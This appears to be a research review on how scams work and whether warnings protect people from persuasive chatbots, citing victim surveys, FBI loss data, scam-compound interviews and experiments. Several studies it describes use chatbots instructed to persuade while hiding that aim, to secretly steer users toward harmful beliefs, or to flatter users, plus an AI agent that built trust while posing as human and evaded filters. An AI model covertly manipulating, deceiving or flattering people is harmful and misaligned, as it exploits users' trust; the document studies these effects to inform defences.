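In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects consumer complaints. Of these, 47 percent had refused to engage with the scammer, 30 percent had engaged but kept their money, and 23 percent had lost money. Only 9 percent of people who had already heard of the scam lost money, compared with 34 percent of those who hadn't.

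Part of that large gap may come from which scams people encountered. Some scams took money from almost none of their targets, while others took it from nearly half.

| Type of scam | Engaged with it | Lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Bogus tax collection | 15% | 3% |
| Phishing | 18% | 4% |
| Tech support | 64% | 32% |
| Fake job | 81% | 25% |
| Online purchase | 84% | 47% |

Suppose that 80 percent of people who got a bogus tax call had heard of that scam, but only 20 percent of people who bought from a fake online shop had heard of theirs. Suppose also that knowing about the scam made no difference to whether people in either group lost money. In the two groups combined, about 10 percent of the people who had heard of their scam would have lost money, compared with 36 percent of those who hadn't. That is almost the same gap as in the survey, even though knowledge protected nobody. The 80 and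 20 percent are invented, so this doesn't show that knowledge is useless. But comparing people who faced the same scam would give much better evidence.

The survey by DeLiema and colleagues also relied on people to remember and truthfully report what they had known before the scam. People who hung up on a scammer may give their own knowledge too much credit, and people who lost money may find it less embarrassing to say they had never heard of the scam. But asking only about current knowledge could have made informed people look like the most frequent victims, because losing money teaches people about scams.

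The survey also left out people who never noticed they had been scammed, because everyone in it had reported the scam. The median loss was $600, compared with $152 in the bureau's reports for 2018, which suggests that people with larger losses were keener to take part.

Knowing about scams in general seemed to help some people refuse immediately. Among those who did, 49 percent said they knew about scammers' methods, compared with 25 percent of people who engaged but kept their money. The second group's most common explanation by far was a feeling that something was not right. Such a feeling isn't always enough, as one respondent recalled suspecting a scam "very early on" but ignoring the suspicion.

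### A fake government agency calls

A behavioural experiment doesn't rely on people to remember or admit that someone fooled them. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) posed as an invented "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area with an average age of 86. The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing, but nobody told them about this experiment. They received letters and phone calls about suspicious activity on a file linked to their retirement and health benefits. A live agent then asked them to confirm personal details.

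Most participants (441) neither answered the calls nor rang the agency. Another 97 responded but were sceptical and gave no information. The remaining 106, or 16 percent of the sample, went along without scepticism or gave out information. Nearly three-quarters of this last group provided personal information, and some gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

Participants completed a questionnaire on scam awareness before the fake calls, so the calls couldn't have affected their answers. The people who went along scored lowest, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. This supports the idea that awareness protects people, but the groups overlapped a lot. In a random pair of one person who went along and one sceptic, the person who went along would be the less aware only about 60 percent of the time. The sceptics also had the highest average scores for financial literacy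 and cognitive ability, which could explain some of the difference.

General distrust didn't seem to matter much. People who went along were about as trusting of others as the sceptics were. Fewer of them reported past fraud (7 percent, compared with 13 percent of the sceptics), though this difference could easily be chance. If it is real, either earlier fraud taught the sceptics to be careful, or the people who went along had failed to notice fraud before. Yu and colleagues identify such failure to notice fraud as a general weakness of victim surveys.

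Like the earlier telephone trials, the experiment included no genuine calls, so it measured people's caution but not their ability to tell scams from genuine calls. Many of the people who never answered may have been out, or may ignore all unknown callers.

### Financial knowledge and confidence

In the Better Business Bureau survey, people who refused to engage answered an average of 3.3 out of 5 finance questions correctly, compared with 2.7 for people who lost money. But DeLiema and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which victims of investment fraud scored higher than other people. Investment fraud victims made up less than 2 percent of the survey sample, so the survey provides little evidence about them.

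Financial knowledge may help against some scams and not others. Someone who understands interest rates may see through a bogus loan. Knowing about investing may not protect people from investment scams, because those who know about it probably also have more money to invest, see more offers and feel able to judge them. Confidence may itself be a danger. Jensen and colleagues list overconfidence about financial knowledge among the risk factors that earlier research identified. That fits the trial in Nigeria, where lessons made people more confident but no more accurate in their judgements.

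### Losses keep rising in the United States

Americans hear a great deal about fraud, yet their reported losses grew about fivefold in five years. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), reported losses from internet crime were $20.9 billion in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024 and $4.2 billion in 2020. The FTC, which keeps separate records, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. Both totals exclude unreported losses.

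Losses have grown even for scams that people have been warned about for years. The table shows losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FBI.

| Type of scam | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, sweepstakes or inheritance | $67 million | $76 million | $136 million |
| Government impersonation | $180 million | $208 million | $413 million |
| Romance and other abuse of trust | $357 million | $389 million | $584 million |
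| Tech support | $590 million | $982 million | $1,041 million |
| Investment | $1,243 million | $1,834 million | $3,519 million |

These figures show that scams don't always die out once people have heard of them. They don't show that warnings failed, because losses might have risen faster without the warnings. Reported losses may also have risen because criminals are contacting more people, victims are more willing to report, or each victim is losing more. Among people over 60, complaints to the FBI rose by 37 percent in 2025 and losses by 59 percent, so the average loss per complaint rose by about 16 percent. The FTC saw a sharp increase in losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

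The ways scammers reach people have also changed. Reported losses to scams that begin on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). In the Better Business Bureau survey, 53 percent of people who encountered a scam on social media lost money, compared with 11 percent of those the scammer phoned. The social media group had only 70 people and faced different scams than the phone group. Still, a move to social media could increase losses even if people were no easier to fool.

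National loss totals also depend on things other than education. Losses fall when a bank blocks a payment and can rise when criminals persuade victims to pay in cryptocurrency instead, even if customers are just as careful as before. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion, more than half of all losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Law enforcement affects the total too. The FBI credits Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, with preventing more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

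It is hard to measure how much banks and shops help people avoid scams. In the Better Business Bureau survey, 20 percent of people who engaged with a scammer said that an organisation had tried to stop the scam. Of these, 51 percent avoided losing money, which is no better than the 57 percent among everyone who engaged, although DeLiema and colleagues call the result promising. The comparison is a little unfair to bank tellers and cashiers because they tend to step in when a customer is about to pay, after many other targets have already backed out. To measure the effect of stepping in, researchers would need to compare people who were all about to pay.

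### AI in real fraud

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give a separate count of complaints that mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, fraudulent payment requests to businesses for $30 million, and romance scams for $19 million.

The true figures could be much higher, because many victims don't know whether a scammer used AI. But some complaints may mention AI for another reason, for example because a fake investment company said it used AI to pick shares. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates the problem using deepfakes, which are fake videos, images or voices made with AI. Of the investment fraud complaints in 2025, about 4,400 mentioned AI and about 62,000 were about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates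 with deepfakes. The complaints don't show how many of those 62,000 involved one. Estimates of deepfake investment fraud could therefore vary fourteenfold, even without accounting for victims who didn't report it.

Cloned voices and faces have fooled people. In 2024, scammers faked everyone else on a video call with an employee of the engineering firm Arup, who then approved a payment of $25 million. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) describes this as the most widely reported case, but finds that scams aimed at families, such as a call from a grandchild who seems to be in trouble, make up a larger share of reported incidents. The FBI's figures for 2025 put reported losses to such "distress" scams at just over $5 million, about a fifth of what Arup lost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that embarrassment keeps some victims of AI-enabled fraud from reporting it, and that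 systematic data remain limited.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. The compounds specialise in romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them to a fake cryptocurrency platform. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day. They used it mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

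Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build trust by itself. 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a university staff member with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent that sent short messages with typos and pauses. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of volunteers and the humans persuaded 18 percent. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

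The trial had so few volunteers that the difference in compliance is about six people. The two partners recommended different apps, the staff members were far less practised than professional scammers, and nobody risked money. The trial is better evidence that an AI can keep up such a relationship for a week than that it is more effective than a criminal. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

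Some volunteers began to doubt that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. In one conversation, the agent overcame this suspicion and formed a close bond with the volunteer. Automatic filters did no better than people at noticing a problem. Three popular ones failed to flag any romance-baiting conversations, probably because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

### Scams that pass a careful person's checks

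Romance-baiting takes much longer than a fake tax demand, but it pays well. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often uses romance-baiting, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, more than any other type of fraud in the FBI report. The average loss was about $117,000 per complaint.

Several of the compounds' methods would satisfy a careful target. A target who suspects a fake profile may ask for a video call, so operators use face-swapping software to make a short one. A target who doubts the investment may put in a small amount and try to withdraw it. The scammers often allow the withdrawal, which makes the platform look legitimate. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, partly so men would not think she was after their money.

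AI has also made clumsy grammar a much less useful sign of a fraudulent email. Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reports that chatbots now help scammers write without the mistakes many people learned to look for. Someone who still relies on this sign may trust a fraudulent email because it is well written.

Other criminals pose as the people who protect the public from fraud. The FBI has warned that criminals take over people's accounts by impersonating banks' support staff. In 2025, it received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, with losses of $360 million. A call about a suspicious payment works best on someone who worries about fraud, because it gives them a reason to act quickly. Some criminals contact people who have already lost money and offer to recover it. They have posed as law firms and as the FBI's own centre for reporting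 internet crime.

Criminals also get around the banks by sending couriers to collect cash or gold from victims. In 2025 the FBI received about 725 complaints about these scams, with an average loss of about $430,000. The victim still has to withdraw the money or buy the gold, but the bank has no transfer to a suspicious account to block.

These methods fit the idea that a wary public pushes scammers towards subtler deception, but the records can't show that wariness caused the change. Cryptocurrency made it easier to move large sums beyond recovery, and trafficking gave the compounds cheap workers with time for long conversations. Both would make slow scams more attractive even if the public had become no warier. The survivor's explanation of her persona is more direct evidence, because it shows scammers planning for a target's doubts. But men worried about women being after their money long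 before fraud-awareness campaigns existed, so those doubts may not have come from the campaigns.

### Why an obvious scam can pay

Scammers do not always respond to wariness by becoming subtler. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, yet *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that 51 percent of emails on a website that collects scam emails mentioned Nigeria, and another 34 percent mentioned another West African country. Herley argues that mentioning Nigeria helps the scammer by putting off people who would never pay.

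Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. A person who replies, asks questions for a week and then backs out has wasted the scammer's time. An absurd story discourages such people from replying, so the scammer can concentrate on the few who are likely to pay.

Herley's model calls a target viable if the scammer would make money by pursuing them. If N people receive the email and a share d of them are viable, the expected profit is

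profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C].

Here t is the share of viable people who reply, G is the gain from each of them, f is the share of other people who reply, and C is the cost of dealing with each of those.

In a made-up example, a scammer has a million targets, 1,000 of them viable, and gains $2,000 from each success. A plausible email draws replies from 50 percent of the viable targets and 10 percent of everyone else. A crude email draws replies from 30 percent of the viable targets but only 0.1 percent of everyone else.

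| Email | Cost of each wasted reply | Victims | Wasted replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | $20 | 500 | 99,900 | −$998,000 |
| Crude | $20 | 300 | 999 | $580,000 |
| Plausible | $0.20 | 500 | 99,900 | $980,000 |
| Crude | $0.20 | 300 | 999 | $600,000 |

When each wasted reply costs $20, the plausible email brings in more victims but loses about $1 million, because almost 100,000 people reply and then don't pay. If a chatbot handles the conversations and cuts that cost to $0.20, the plausible email earns far more than the crude one. With these numbers, the plausible email earns more once a wasted reply costs less than about $4.

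In the model, a wary public can lead scammers to tell either less believable stories or more believable ones. Scammers do well to scare sceptics off with a ridiculous story while talking to them takes a lot of work, but once it takes little, it makes more sense to write something sceptics might believe. Someone who has always dismissed Nigerian prince emails may therefore have learned little about how easily they can be fooled, since those emails were never meant to convince them. The software engineer Manish Goregaokar gives a similar warning in Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. He argues that AI makes sophisticated cons cheaper and that people who feel too clever for the crude ones should expect better ones.

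Wariness would still protect people in this model. If an awareness campaign halved the number of viable targets, the scam using a plausible email and a chatbot would have 250 victims instead of 500. The scammer would still make about $480,000 and so would have no reason to stop.

Cheap chatbot conversations would also weaken scam-baiting, one of the defences Herley proposes. Scam-baiters are volunteers who waste scammers' time with long, pointless exchanges. Herley calculates that adding enough false targets to make viable ones ten times rarer could cut the number of victims a thousandfold or more in some cases. But that depends on scammers losing time or money on false targets, and a chatbot can talk to a scam-baiter all day for very little money.

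Herley inferred his explanation from the wording of emails, not from scammers' accounts. Some scammers may just copy a story that worked for someone else. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues provide some independent support, because operators drop people who keep expressing doubts and save their effort for more promising targets. But these operators open with a believable message, such as a text to a "wrong number", and filter people during the conversation rather than with an absurd first message. The worked example also assumes that people would reply to plausible emails at the same rate however many they received. If every scammer switched to plausible emails, people might stop replying to strangers.

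In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted that chatbots would remove the labour cost on which Herley's argument depends and let one scammer run thousands of conversations at once. According to The Debrief, researchers who studied AI-written phishing emails calculated that AI could make attacks on groups of about 10,000 people up to 50 times more profitable.

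Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87 percent of the workforce in the scam operation they mapped handled early conversations, which a chatbot could largely take over. By 2025, a few compounds were testing ways for one worker to chat with several targets at once, but no insider described a scam that ran entirely on AI. The main obstacle to automation was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI models. Compounds also had their most experienced people handle the final stage, when the victim hands over the money.

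## Experiments that warn people about persuasive chatbots

In chatbot experiments, researchers choose at random whom to warn, which avoids the main weakness of the scam records. Everyone then talks to a chatbot meant to change their minds, and the researchers compare how much each group's opinions change.

### A warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments of this kind. In the first, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before and after the conversation, they answered four questions on 0–100 scales, such as how strongly they supported denser housing in their neighbourhood. They also chose whether $100 should go to a charity that works against gentrification or one that promotes zoning reform. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5.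 The chatbot argued against each participant's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

The general warning, only a few sentences long, said that language models make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5).

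On average, the warning kept people's opinions only 2.06 points closer to where they started on the 100-point scale, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned participants moved. "About half" is a fair summary of the percentage reductions, which Orchinik and Rand calculated for each topic and then averaged. The two figures differ because averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points.

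Some of the 8.4 points may also not be persuasion. Someone who carelessly answers 90 when they really mean 80 will probably answer closer to 80 the second time. Because the chatbot was arguing for a lower number, this drift looks like persuasion even if the conversation had no effect. The comparison between warned and unwarned people doesn't have this problem, because the warning was assigned at random and both groups should drift equally. If drift explains part of the 8.4 points, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentage suggests.

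In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue. They moved 3.5 points less than unwarned people, while those who read only the general warning moved 3.2 points less. Both estimates have a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect of the extra detail. But the older forewarning studies also found little difference between the two kinds of warning. If general warnings do work about as well, that would be useful, because anyone can issue one without knowing what the chatbot's operator has told it to do.

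The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was targeted. But it is only weak evidence of discernment, because people could trust AI in general as much as before and still dismiss everything this chatbot told them, including what was true.

### Why an AI label doesn't help

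Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. This identity disclosure doesn't tell people what the system is trying to do. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared it with intent disclosure, which does.

The researchers had 1,500 British adults each talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They chose these policies because chatbots had changed many people's minds about them in earlier research. The chatbot represented a campaign for the policy. The researchers instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them.

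A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content. They couldn't skip the card for ten seconds, and they then saw a banner throughout the chat. For the remaining third, the card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
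|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The intent disclosure halved the shift, while the label had almost no effect. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out an effect of the label larger than about 2 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 98 percent remembered it afterwards, but they already knew what it disclosed. Even without a label, 98 percent knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label.

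That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also fail when they tell people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, had 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The argument carried a label naming an AI model as the author, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Only 31 percent of the unlabelled group thought AI had written it. The messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error under 2 points.

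Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in July 2024, and people may react differently now. But the label might still fail, because knowing that a machine wrote an argument doesn't give a reader any particular reason to think the argument is wrong or one-sided.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the reverse of a warning by leading some people to think that a chatbot was human. The chatbot argued with each of 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another dubious belief that they held. Some participants learned that they were talking to an AI, while others were led to expect an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the two groups. In the "expert" group, 45 percent wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human, and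 21 percent suspected an AI.

However, a newer experiment by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference. They recruited American and British adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines and had a chatbot dispute a conspiracy theory each participant believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by 7 points if they knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13 if they thought they were talking to a student, journalist or trainee social worker. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become more cautious about chatbots, especially on health.

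If so, just knowing that they are talking to a machine now makes some people harder to persuade. But Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the "human" group for doubting that their partner was human, and nobody in the AI group could be removed for that reason. Those 87 people may have been the hardest to persuade. By a rough calculation, if none of them had changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average drop in the "human" group from 13 points to about 9, leaving little difference between the groups.

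### Advertisements, purchases and hidden tactics

Telling people that someone is trying to influence them doesn't always help either. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to people's personalities. Across three studies with 1,767 participants, people found the tailored advertisements more persuasive than the others, and the warnings made no meaningful difference. Perhaps the warnings gave people little reason to reject the advertisements, because an argument can suit someone's personality and still be sound.

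Warnings also did little for shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 27 percent of people chose one. When the researchers instructed it to promote them, 61 percent did.

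Another group learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some of the books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book. In this group, 55.5 percent chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the unwarned group. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a drop of up to about 12 points is within the margin of error. Even that would be only about a third of what the promotion added. The comparison isn't perfect, because Salvi and colleagues tested the unwarned group in January and the warned group in February.

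It is also unclear how much the promotion harmed anyone. A sponsored book may be just as enjoyable as an unsponsored one, and people who had faced the sales pitch were about as likely as other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead.

Shoppers may resist less than people discussing politics because they have no position to defend. Someone who opposes a policy already knows some arguments against it, and a warning can prompt them to use those arguments. A person choosing between two unfamiliar novels has no such arguments to use when the chatbot praises one and describes the other with little enthusiasm.

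The largest reduction in persuasion came from notices that appeared during the conversation and pointed to particular sentences. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards harmful conclusions, such as that they should take big risks with their money. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained the hidden motive behind it. People without the notices moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

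This doesn't show that such notices work better than a warning beforehand, because the chatbots, topics and participants all differed from those in the other experiments. The notices would also be hard to provide in real life, because they drew on a plan of each tactic that Smith and colleagues had the chatbot make before writing its reply. When the researchers had another AI model identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly matched those of two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

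### What unwarned participants suggest about ambient expectation

None of these experiments tested ambient expectation directly, but their control groups provide some indirect evidence. Most of the unwarned participants had presumably grown up with stories about treacherous machines and seen a lot of worrying news about AI. Their views still moved by about 8 points in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, 13 in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's and 15 in Smith and colleagues'. A warning of a few sentences just before a political conversation reduced the movement by about half. This suggests that a reminder at the right moment adds protection that background familiarity does not.

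This is only an inference. As in the phishing trials, practically everyone had presumably heard of the danger already. That general expectation clearly didn't make people immune, but it may have given them some protection, since people who had never heard of the danger might have been persuaded even more than the control groups were.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's questionnaire after the conversation, even unwarned people tended to agree slightly that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them, with an average of about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Many of them probably noticed, at least in hindsight, and changed their views anyway. A reminder might still make people more critical. The intent disclosure raised that average by about 0.6 points, and people who saw it reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. Twice as many of them openly disagreed with the chatbot.

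This fits the older finding that warnings work by prompting people to think of objections. But the participants described their thinking only after giving their final opinions, so those who hadn't changed their minds may just have remembered thinking of more objections than they really did.

### Could something else explain the results?

Participants might have been trying to please the researchers. Someone who has just read a warning about manipulation can guess that the researchers expect resistance, and may report a smaller change of opinion than they had. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is less likely to explain a decision with real consequences, and Orchinik and Rand included a donation. However, they averaged it with the four opinion questions, so their result can't rule out a demand effect. Open disagreement increased in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chats, which shows that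 the disclosure changed more than the final ratings, but people could also have disagreed to please a researcher.

The shopping experiment adds to this worry because it found no clear benefit from a warning on its main outcome, a choice that participants expected to have real consequences. Either demand effects inflated the results of the other experiments, or warnings protect opinions better than they protect purchases. An experiment that measured both opinions and purchases after the same warning could help separate these explanations.

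Novelty is another possible explanation. Few participants would have seen a card quoting a chatbot's secret instructions before, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that its effect may weaken as people get used to it. In the mock banking app that Akesson and colleagues tested, messages about possible losses no longer worked by the third payment. If every chatbot opened with the same notice, many users would probably stop reading it.

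Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also had short conversations with the chatbot, of two to six rounds of messages, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. In the older forewarning studies, a few minutes of unrelated puzzles were enough to cancel a warning's effect. A notice read when installing a chatbot may therefore give little protection in a conversation months later. The chatbot also had no information about who had seen a disclosure, so it couldn't adjust its messages to account for one.

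The experiments may understate the benefit of warnings because participants had to complete at least two rounds with the chatbot before they could move on. Outside an experiment, someone who learns that a campaign has told a chatbot to change their mind can close the chat.

These objections give good reason to doubt that warnings would still halve persuasion in everyday use. They give much less support to the idea that a general expectation of AI deception protects people well enough, because they don't explain why the unwarned groups' reported views shifted so much. Demand effects might explain some of that shift, if people reported changing their minds because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

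### When the chatbot is right

A warning can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to persuade participants of the consensus view among academic economists without making anything up.

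Before the conversation, some Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of the warning added true facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The milder warning reduced this correction by 23 percent and the stronger one by 28 percent. Among people who strongly believed the misconception at the start, 34 percent of the unwarned group completely changed their minds, compared with 22 percent of those who saw the stronger warning. The warnings didn't make people disengage. Those who read the stronger one wrote and argued more, much like the participants who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure,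 but in this experiment they were usually defending a mistaken belief.

The stronger version also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots and made them less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. If they stop using AI this way, they could miss corrections to other mistakes too.

A fourth group read a more even-handed caution that AI systems can still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the final word on contested issues. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that this had practically no effect, and their margin of error makes a reduction of more than about 17 percent unlikely. Orchinik and Rand's general warning was also short and named no political side, yet it worked. The most obvious difference is that it mentioned motives and manipulation, while the even-handed caution described bias as a flaw that designers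 try to fix. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. But if the wording matters this much, a vague reminder that AI isn't perfect may do little to protect people.

The same problem affects the more encouraging results. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, an automated fact-check rated about 96 percent of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so people who read the intent disclosure were mostly resisting true statements. Some of that resistance was sensible, because a campaign can mislead people by presenting some true facts and leaving out others. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to an honest or a deceptive chatbot, so they can't show whether a warning helps people tell the two apart.

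DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans and Democrats opposite things about the same chatbot, and both groups became harder to correct. A politician or company that dislikes an accurate chatbot's answers could easily misuse such warnings in the same way.

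## Experiments in which people distrust an AI system and still follow it

Short warnings roughly halved persuasion in the experiments with political chatbots. They have been less effective against chatbots that flatter people, and people often keep believing a fake video after learning that it is fake. In several experiments, an AI system still influenced people who thought worse of it or knew that it was misleading them.

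### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone. The researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by instructing it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. For a third group, the banner also included the sentence "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group's banner included both of these and added that this behavior harms people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

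Participants then rated the chatbot. They also rated how much they had been in the right and whether they should do anything to repair the conflict, such as apologise. The table shows how the two flattery warnings changed the average answers, in standard deviations.

| Outcome, compared with no label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
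| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The flattery warnings made people think slightly worse of the chatbot. Even with the largest change, −0.18, only about 57 percent of unwarned people trusted the chatbot more than the average warned person did. Neither warning significantly changed how people saw their own conflict.

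Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how it influences them, but the evidence for a gap is weaker than that description suggests. The drop in people's belief that they had been in the right was nearly as large as the drop in perceived objectivity, and the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their margins of error don't rule out a drop of that size. The result for willingness to repair the conflict is firmer, since the stronger warning probably increased it by no more than 0.09.

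Everyone in the experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the results can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. The changed ratings could also be partly a demand effect, because the labels hinted at how to answer a question about objectivity.

### Judging people by a video known to be fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a filmed confession when they know it is fake. They ran three experiments with 673 participants. In the first two, a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that this specific video was a deepfake.

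The table shows the share of each group who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Participants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the deepfake without a warning | – | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Saw it after a specific warning | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Saw it after a warning and believed it was fake | 53.8% | 44.7% | 50.0% |
| Saw a version with the confession obscured | 12.0% | 10.4% | – |

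Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that most participants relied on the video despite the warning. "About half" would be more accurate, because the share was 53 percent across the three experiments and below half in the second. It also includes people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked about guilt. The warning clearly helped. In the second experiment, it removed about half of the deepfake's effect, which is similar to the result for political chatbots. What is harder to explain is that people who accepted that the video was fake relied on it almost as often as warned participants in general. (In the second experiment, this group includes some people who had read only a general warning.)

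The task may be part of the explanation. Participants judged a fictional character based on a fake video within the story, and some may have answered as they would about a character in a film. Few viewers would call a film's murderer innocent because the murder was staged. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though nothing in participants' written explanations suggested that the set-up had confused them.

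The researchers also excluded people who couldn't answer a question about what happened in the video. This may have removed some of the people who took the warning most seriously and stopped paying attention. In the first experiment, 29 people failed this check. Even if all 29 had seen the warning and ignored the video, 38 percent of the warned group would still have relied on it.

Some participants in the second experiment read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The reminder didn't make them more likely to think the deepfake was fake, but it made them less sure that the official was guilty. It had the same effect on people who watched a real video of the confession, so it apparently made people doubt videos in general.

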